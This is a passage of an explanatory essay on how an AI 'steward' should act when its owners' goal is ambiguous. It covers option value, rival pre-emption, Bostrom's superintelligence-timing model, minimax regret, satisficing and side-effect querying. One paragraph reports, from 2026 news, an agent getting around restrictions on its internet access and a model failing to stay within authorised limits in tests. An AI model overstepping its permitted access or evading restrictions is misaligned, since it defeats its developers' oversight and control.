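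Suppose the owners' permit to dig might lapse before the steward learns what they meant, and the channel would then stay shut for good. Waiting is worth 8.1 times the chance that the permit survives. Opening now is worth 5, so the steward should wait unless the chance of a lapse is above 38%.

### A neighbour with a digger

A neighbour on the far shore may also open the channel. Let r be the chance that this happens next period, just before the steward gets its answer and can act.

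If the neighbour's channel has the same results as the steward's own, the owners get the extra fish and the lineages merge. That is worth 5 on average, or 4.5 today because it comes a period late:

waiting = (1 − r) × 8.1 + r × 4.5 = 8.1 − 3.6r

This is more than 5 as long as r is below 3.1/3.6, or about 86%. The neighbour can't do much damage here, because at worst the steward gets the result of its own hasty choice one period late. MichaelA makes a related point about irreversibility, which is that someone who causes a change early makes less of a lasting difference if it would soon have happened anyway.

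Now suppose that whoever digs first keeps the extra fish. If the neighbour digs, the steward's owners get no fish but still lose the lineages, if those were what they cared about. That is worth 0.1 × −40 = −4, or −3.6 today:

waiting = (1 − r) × 8.1 − r × 3.6 = 8.1 − 11.7r

Waiting is now better only if r is below 3.1/11.7, or about 26%.

These limits are much lower if the answer is slow to come. The table gives the highest chance per period at which the steward should still wait:

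| What may happen first | Answer certain next period | 30% chance of an answer each period |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour digs, with the same results | 86% | 54% |
| Permit lapses | 38% | 10% |
| Neighbour digs and takes the fish | 26% | 6% |

A rival can even give the steward a reason to do something it expects to be harmful. If losing the lineages counted for 100 instead of 40, opening the channel would be worth −1, and a steward with no neighbour would never open it without an answer. But if the neighbour would take the fish and is more than 53% likely to dig, waiting is worth less than −1, so the steward should dig first.

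"If we don't, someone else will" can therefore be a valid argument, but it is easy to abuse, because a steward that wants to dig only has to overestimate how likely the neighbour is to dig. The steward should also check whether it can stop the neighbour. If the loss is 40 again, and the neighbour would take the fish and is more than 26% likely to dig, a binding agreement that neither will dig before the answer arrives is worth 3.1 to the steward, which is the whole net gain from waiting.

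### When both sides would rather wait

So far we have treated the neighbour's action as an event that happens with a certain probability. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of investment models, describes models that treat a competitor's arrival in the same way. These models imply that firms should invest earlier, but they can't explain why the competitor enters the market. Explaining that requires a model in which each side responds to the other.

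Suppose the neighbour is another careful steward, with the same figures and the same uncertainty. Whoever digs first gets all the extra fish, and if they dig together they get half each. Both suffer the full loss if the lineages mattered. If both wait for the answer, they will dig together if it favours digging. These are the first steward's expected values:

| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour opens now |
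|---|---|---|
| Steward waits | 4.05 | −4 |
| Steward opens now | 5 | 0.5 |

The steward does better by opening now whatever the neighbour does, and the same is true for the neighbour. So both dig and get 0.5 each, although they would have got 4.05 each if both had waited. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. If adopting first is more profitable, each firm wants to move slightly before the other, which pushes adoption earlier until the leader makes no more profit than the follower. They showed that this equality doesn't hold in general with more than two firms.

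They also found an exception. If a firm gains little by pre-empting the other, both can adopt late, at the date that is best for them jointly, and neither has a reason to adopt earlier. The same is true of the lake if both sets of owners can enjoy all the extra fish, whichever steward digs. Each steward then gets 8.1 if both wait and 5 by digging now, so each can safely wait if it expects the other to.

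In 2002, Grenadier modelled firms that can keep adding capacity, and found that competition removes most of the value of waiting. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, argued that this result requires each firm to stick to its plan whatever the others do. If firms can react, any of them can invest sooner and take the others' opportunities to grow. In their equilibrium, the option to delay is worth nothing, and every firm invests as soon as the expected benefits cover the cost. A firm facing such competition would build Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory at once for an expected profit of 600, although a firm without rivals could get 773 by waiting.

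Later work has found conditions under which more of the value survives. In *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, Novy-Marx (2007) let the competing firms differ from one another and found that they still delayed, passing up some projects that would have been profitable on average. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* examines two firms that invest repeatedly in a growing market. If demand is very volatile, or if the market grows at close to the risk-free interest rate, the firms invest together at the date that is best for society. Waiting is especially attractive under these conditions, because there is a lot to learn or because delay loses little.

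Competition can also cause too much waiting. If the second firm to enter a market can learn from the first one's mistakes, each may hold back, hoping the other will go first. So having a rival is not enough reason for the steward to hurry. It also needs to know whether the first to dig takes something from the other, and whether the rival would wait if the steward did.

### Will anyone use the option?

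The steward may not make the later decision itself. Suppose the owners will replace it next period, and its successor has a chance u of acting on the answer. If the successor would otherwise open the channel without reading the answer, keeping the channel shut is worthwhile when u is above 14%. If it would otherwise let the neighbour dig and take the fish, u has to be above about 73%.

Philosophers have debated a much larger version of this problem, in which people are unsure whether humanity's future will contain more good than bad. In 2013, Nick Bostrom argued that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. William MacAskill added in 2014 that extinction is irreversible, while a surviving humanity can always choose to die out later. On this view, preventing extinction is worthwhile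 even for someone who fears the future may be bad.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Rozendal's philosophy thesis, objects that an option is valuable only if someone will be able and willing to use it. Later generations would have to notice that the future looked bad, care about it impartially, and be coordinated enough to change course. But people like that would probably have made the future good already. Gloor made a similar argument about the long reflection.

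The option to stop prevents less harm if wise people are less likely to be in control in terrible futures than in good ones. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and wise people are in control in 50 of them. Only one of those 50 is heading somewhere terrible, and they stop it. Of the other 50, 25 are heading somewhere terrible and nobody stops them. The option to stop therefore prevents one terrible future out of 26. If wise people were just as common in terrible futures as in good ones, it would prevent 13.

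*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several statements of this objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that indifferent or malicious agents, who would probably cause most of the harm, would make worse decisions than we would today. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that if people settle distant parts of space before they have reflected together, they may be too far apart to coordinate. The post concludes that some effort should go into making the future better if humanity survives, instead of relying on later generations to fix it. It doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

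Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. After long reflection, even careful people might have some suffering left to prevent, and they will know things about the world that could change which risks look worst. He only denies that option value is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who gives a small credence to the views that favour it.

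A commenter objected to the post's title because the argument concerns extinction and doesn't show that keeping options open fails in general, which seems right. Bostrom originally called for a humanity with "a propensity to use [its powers] wisely", so he was already asking for more than survival. But the post's argument does show that survival alone keeps options open much less than it seems to.

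It applies less when the decision-maker is known. Another commenter thought option value works best when the person keeping the option is also the one who will use it, though even that person might become selfish or lose their ideals. So leaving the channel shut is only part of keeping the choice open. The lake's owners can also preserve the evidence, write down why the channel is shut, and choose a successor who will read the explanation.

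### How much does delay lose?

Bostrom has produced two well-known estimates, which support opposite conclusions. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has 10¹³ stars and each can support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of hurrying. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

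Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could cure ageing. For each person who dies first, that opportunity has expired. He takes the average remaining life to be 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, the latter being what people could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and a failed launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

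(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which means a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is more attractive if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and k the rate at which the risk of catastrophe shrinks. Bostrom's assumptions imply that life expectancy is greatest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

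(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

The faster research reduces the risk, the lower this threshold is. The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
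| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The waits in the table are longest when progress is moderate, because if progress is slow, people die while little improves, and if it is fast, the work is soon done. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the waits in the 10% row to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready but before its developers release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends developing the system quickly until that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years.

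In another model, developers don't know the risk but can run imperfect safety tests. In one scenario, tests increased the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety research sped up after about 16 months, tests shortened the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raised the risk. Both results were improvements by the model's standard, because developers could launch early when the tests went well and hold back when they didn't.

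Critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* have attacked its premises more than its arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls its position accelerationist, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One reader commented that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in support of going faster anyway. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible one.

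The 97% figure is particularly easy to misuse. At that level of risk, everyone almost certainly dies at once, and the average looks good only because of a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Bostrom also tried a version in which extra years of life matter less the more years one already has, which made immediate launch less attractive, though most of the recommended delays remained short.

The two estimates differ mainly in whose losses they count. So someone unsure whether to care about everyone who might ever live, or only about people alive now, can't say how much would be lost by waiting a decade. The steward has the same problem on a small scale, since waiting one period loses 1 if the owners wanted more fish and nothing if they wanted both lineages.

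Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could drive development to less cautious groups or become permanent. He sees fewer dangers in a pause by a single developer that is ahead of its competitors, since the pause ends when they catch up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so such a pause would be short.

AI companies faced this problem in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models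 after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, Reuters reported. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. All of these decisions concerned safety and security, and none of the companies was waiting to find out how an AI system should interpret its values.

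## What if no probabilities can be given to the interpretations?

Most of the steward's calculations have used a credence of 0.9 in the fish-count reading. A real steward might have no good way to estimate this number, because nobody keeps statistics on what instructions like the owners' turn out to mean. Policy analysts use the term *deep uncertainty* when people can list the possibilities but can't say how likely each one is.

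The philosopher John Broome advises people in this position to make their best guess anyway and maximise expected value. The usual worry about this advice is that the best plan on one guess may be disastrous on other guesses that fit the evidence just as well (Mogensen and Thorstad, *Tough enough?*, 2022).

Suppose the steward has a third option, a channel with a gate. The gated channel helps fewer fish, but the steward can shut it if the lineages start to interbreed. This option is worth +4 on the fish-count reading and −2 on the lineage reading. If the steward has to make a permanent choice and gives the lineage reading a credence of 10%, the open channel is best, with an expected value of 5 against 3.4 for the gated one. Above about 14%, the gated channel is better, and above 67% the steward should build nothing. So a steward that can't tell 10% from 15% can't use expected value to choose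 between the two channels.

### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an option on a given reading is the value of the best available option on that reading minus the value of the option itself. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret across all readings is smallest. The usual source is *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage.

| | Value if the goal meant the number of fish | Value if it meant both lineages | Regrets | Largest regret |
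|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the channel | +10 | −40 | 0 and 40 | 40 |
| Leave it shut | 0 | 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Build the gate | +4 | −2 | 6 and 2 | 6 |

The steward should build the gate, and it can work this out without giving the interpretations probabilities. Under the worst-case rule from *Be Considerate*, usually called *maximin*, it would leave the channel shut, because the worst outcome is 0 with the channel shut and −2 with the gate, however many fish the gate might have added.

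If the steward may choose between plans at random, it can do slightly better than by simply building the gate. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) treats the minimax-regret plan as a lottery over several plans. If the steward builds the gate with probability 10/11 and opens the channel with probability 1/11, its average regret is 5.45 on either reading, compared with up to 6 for the gate alone. This seems a poor reason to take a 1-in-11 chance of merging the lineages for good, because the steward digs only once and won't get the average result.

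### Two ways to change the answer

The rule still depends on a common scale, which the owners never supplied. If we multiply every value on the lineage reading by ten, the largest regrets become 400 for opening the channel, 10 for leaving it shut and 20 for the gate, so the steward builds nothing. If we divide by ten instead, they become 4, 10 and 6, and the steward opens the channel. In the rule's defense, expected value has the same problem. With the original credences, the tenfold increase changes the option with the highest expected value from the open channel to the gate.

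Some analysts use *relative regret*, which divides each shortfall by the best result available on that reading. The units cancel, but the choice depends on where each scale's zero is set. Suppose the lake is already worth 100 on each reading. The gate's relative regrets are 6/110 and 2/100, so its largest is about 5.5%, compared with 9.1% for leaving the channel shut. If the lake's starting value on the lineage reading were only 20, the gate's largest relative regret would be 2/20, or 10%, and the steward would leave the channel shut instead.

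The other weakness concerns options that nobody takes. Suppose the steward could also turn most of the lake into protected breeding pools. The pools would make both lineages more secure, which is worth +20 on the lineage reading, but would leave far fewer fish, which is worth −50 on the other reading. Adding this option raises the best possible result on the lineage reading from 0 to 20.

| | Largest regret without the pools | Largest regret with the pools available |
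|---|---|---|
| Open the channel | 40 | 60 |
| Leave it shut | 10 | 20 |
| Build the gate | 6 | 22 |
| Build the pools | – | 60 |

The steward now leaves the channel shut. It rejects the pools, but their availability has changed its choice between the other options.

Defenders of the rule consider the pools relevant. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who used regret in policy analysis at the RAND Corporation, argued that regret suits people who want to avoid choices that later look foolish compared with the available alternatives. If the owners cared about the lineages, a steward that passed up the pools missed a gain of 20. Adding a leakier gate, or any other option that is no better on either reading than one already available, also doesn't change how the rule ranks the existing options, because the best result on each reading stays the same.

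That is a good reply for an official who has to answer to critics, but it is less convincing for the steward. The gate is still better than the shut channel by 4 on one reading and worse by 2 on the other. A neighbour who wanted the channel shut could get his way by suggesting pools that he knew nobody would build.

### One species, two verdicts

In conservation, Bishop used a rule based on the worst case to defend the safe minimum standard. He and Ready later undermined this defence in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (Ready and Bishop, 1991), which compared two equally plausible ways of describing the decision as a game against nature. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss meant saving the species in one game and letting it go extinct in the other. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory can't justify the standard, although they still found it intuitively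 appealing.

The lake shows how such a reversal can happen even when the fish, the readings and the differences between the options stay the same. If we measure losses against the world with the channel shut, opening it might lose 40 and leaving it shut loses nothing, so the steward should leave it shut. If we measure them against the world with the channel open, leaving it shut might lose the 10 from extra fish and opening it loses nothing, so the steward should open it.

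Minimax regret avoids this problem because it only compares options under the same reading. The largest regret is 40 for opening the channel and 10 for leaving it shut, whatever zero point we use. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, replied to Ready and Bishop that game theory can give the standard a consistent justification. But minimax regret doesn't always favour preservation. If merging the lineages lost only 5, the largest regrets would be 5 for opening the channel and 10 for leaving it shut, so the steward would open it.

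### Good enough on every reading

*Satisficing* means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends *robust satisficing* when probabilities are unknown or imprecise. The chooser decides what result would be acceptable, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

If the owners will accept nothing worse than −5 on either reading, opening the channel fails and the other two options pass. Adding the breeding pools changes nothing, because they fail too. The steward still has to choose between the gate and the shut channel on other grounds. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating a floor like this as a requirement, not as a complete rule for choosing, so that the chooser can still rule out an acceptable option that is plainly worse than another acceptable one.

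A single floor of −5 also needs a common scale. The owners could avoid this by setting a floor for each reading in its own terms, for example at least 4,800 fish in total and at least 1,500 of each lineage. Nobody then has to say how many fish a lineage is worth, which seems the best reason to use floors when the uncertainty is about values. But floors are crude, because missing one by a single fish counts the same as losing every fish in the lake. Someone also has to decide where to set them.

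Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap* method applies the same idea to a best guess that may be wrong. The chooser sets the lowest acceptable result and works out, for each option, how far the truth could be from the guess before the result falls below that level. The most robust option is the one that stays acceptable under the largest error. The method does not require probabilities for the errors.

Suppose the steward's best guess is a 10% chance that the lineages matter. The table shows how many percentage points too low that guess could be before each option's expected value becomes unacceptable:

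| Lowest acceptable expected value | Open the channel | Build the gate | Leave it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 57 | Any error |
| 1 | 8 | 40 | Never acceptable |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | Never acceptable |
| 4 | 2 | Not acceptable even if the guess is right | Never acceptable |

As the owners demand more, the most robust option goes from the shut channel to the gate and then to the open channel.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that info-gap analysis is maximin applied only to the neighbourhood of the guess. If the guess is poor, tolerating errors near it offers little reassurance. With a required value of 1, the gate tolerates an error of 40 percentage points from the guess of 10%, but if the right figure were 90%, the gate would be worth −1.4. Info-gap analysis is therefore better suited to a steward that partly trusts its 10% than to one that has no idea.

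### How policy analysts use these rules

Lempert and his colleagues developed *robust decision-making* (RDM) at RAND around 2000. Analysts simulate many possible futures, see where each plan does badly, and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two:

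- They built a simulated economy in which many different people and firms decide what energy to use.
- They limited each uncertain quantity to a plausible range and had a program select 1,611 combinations to stand for the rest.
- They picked out the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and calculated each policy's regret as these varied.
- They then asked how likely certain conditions would have to be for each policy to come out ahead.

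The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people could learn about them by using them. The final step of such an analysis is to search the full range of futures for cases where the recommended plan fails, and use these to improve it.

RDM's developers often describe it as a way to expose trade-offs, not to choose a plan. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of planning a flood wall, where early results may suggest new designs. Finding new options in this way could be the most useful part of RDM for the steward. If it noticed that every plan either left too few fish or merged the lineages, it would have a reason to invent something like the gate.

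Mogensen and Thorstad raise a difficulty for any rule that prefers whatever does well in "more" of the possibilities. Counting possibilities seems to treat them as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities that the rule was supposed to avoid. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed an early measure of robustness, the fraction of acceptable long-run plans that remain possible after a first decision. If the steward has ten acceptable plans and opening the channel rules out six, the measure is 0.4. Rosenhead and colleagues noted that using their measure amounts to giving every plan equal probability and every acceptable plan the same value. Like relative reachability, the measure also changes if the steward divides the same possibilities more finely.

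Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may have an answer if one counts probability distributions instead of outcomes. If the evidence doesn't single out any distribution as correct, the size of a group of distributions isn't the probability that the group contains the correct one. They find the objection harder to answer when counting possible states of the world, since exactly one of those is real. Readings of an instruction are like states in this respect if one of them is right. If none is, counting them seems more like counting votes.

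Mogensen and Thorstad use voting to argue for satisficing. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed considering every possible credence, with equal weight, and choosing the option that is best for the largest share of them. In the lake example, opening is best for 14% of credences, the gate for 53% and the shut channel for 33%, so the gate wins. Adding a wider gate, worth +5 and −3.5, splits the vote between the two gates. The wide gate gets 28% and the original 27%, so the shut channel wins with 33%.

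If each credence can instead count in favor of every option that meets a fixed standard, adding a similar option doesn't reduce an option's support. With a required expected value of 1, the original gate is acceptable under 50% of credences whether or not a wider one is available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer fixed standards to regret, which RDM usually uses. They add that an outcome can be catastrophic even when nothing better was possible.

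But they don't claim to have settled the matter, since some other voting method might be better than approval. They also found little evidence about results, because the effects of long-term policies aren't known yet and studies of RDM have looked at how people use the tools. They set aside uncertainty about values. RAND's definition of a robust strategy includes doing well by different measures of value, but the case for using these rules on an ambiguous goal has had much less scrutiny than the case for using them on an uncertain climate.

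### Planning without knowing the reward

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) applies minimax regret to an agent that knows how its actions change the world but knows only limits on its reward function, such as a range for each reward. The agent looks for the policy whose largest regret, over all reward functions within those limits, is smallest.

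Finding it is hard, because the agent has to compare each policy with the best policy for every possible reward. Regan and Boutilier first collect the *nondominated* policies, which are those that are best for at least one permitted reward. Their program starts a list with one such policy, then tests changes to a single action in a single state. If a changed policy would be better than every policy on the list for some permitted reward, the program adds the best policy for that reward. The list is complete when no single change to any policy on it produces such an improvement.

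The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate quantities the reward contains. These are averages from problems with 64 states:

| Uncertain quantities in the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies often works nearly as well as the full one. In problems with 256 states and six quantities, 500 policies were enough to bring the calculated regret within 2% of the exact figure. Collecting them took under two hours, and each regret calculation took less than half a second. Regan and Boutilier later conceded in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that the full list is generally too long to be much help, and proposed revising a partial one as the agent learns more about the reward.

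An agent can also use regret to decide what to ask. Unlike maximin, regret puts an upper limit on how much the agent could gain from knowing its goal better. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier used the current minimax-regret policy to choose questions for the user. Regret fell quickly, and the agent could often prove that its policy was optimal while much of the reward was still unknown.

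### Which side effects to ask about

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies this to an agent that doesn't know what it may disturb. The agent sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until the user gives permission. A steward that listed "lineages separate" as uncertain would keep the channel shut without assigning probabilities to the interpretations.

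The user will answer only one short set of questions, so the agent has to choose them well. Suppose the steward may ask about one thing. If the owners allow it, opening the channel would gain 10 and lowering the water level would gain 4. If the steward asks about the channel, the worst case is that the owners refuse but would have let it lower the water, a regret of 4. If it asks about the water, it might miss the 10 from the channel. It should therefore ask about the channel. (If it knew that the owners almost never allow digging, asking about the water could be better, but minimax regret doesn't use that information.)

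Zhang and colleagues' method first removes questions that couldn't affect the agent's plans. In their example, a robot crossing a building to turn off a switch doesn't need to ask about a box that no good route would disturb. They tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. It found the best questions as reliably as checking every combination, but much faster. A simpler method that chose questions greedily did well when it could ask very few questions, but less well when it had more to choose from. The new method's advantage was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets.

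Reversibility affects which questions are worth asking. In one version, the robot may open some doors if it closes them again before it finishes. The greedy method used both of its questions on a single door, because favorable answers would let the robot leave it open. The minimax-regret method used its questions on the door and a carpet, because permission to leave a door open saves only one step.

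If no plan avoids every uncertain side effect, the agent has to ask about those effects before it can act. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same three researchers, studies how the agent can find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

### When the rules favour a bold choice

Minimax regret is less cautious than its reputation suggests. It compares the most the steward could lose by acting with the most it could miss by not acting, regardless of whether either can be undone. Suppose the extra fish from an open channel were worth +50, with everything else unchanged. The largest regrets would be 40 for opening the channel, 50 for leaving it shut and 46 for the gate, so the steward would open the channel. It would do so even with good evidence that the fish-count reading was only 1% likely, when opening would have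 an expected value of about −39. An agent that knows something about the probabilities shouldn't disregard that knowledge to use this rule.

Satisficing favours bold choices when the standard is high. If a village needs a gain of at least 5 to survive, the gate and the shut channel fail on both readings. The open channel and the breeding pools each succeed on one, so the rule leaves only the two most drastic options. A standard that only rules out disaster favours caution instead. The people who set the standard therefore largely decide how cautious the steward will be.

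The prospect of an answer makes waiting much more attractive under minimax regret. If the steward is sure to learn the correct reading next period, waiting loses at most 1, the value of getting the extra fish a period late, while the gate could lose 6. Rather than build the gate for good, the steward should be willing to wait up to eight periods for an answer that is sure to come, whatever its credences. But if the answer might never come, waiting could lose the full 10, and the steward should build the gate now.
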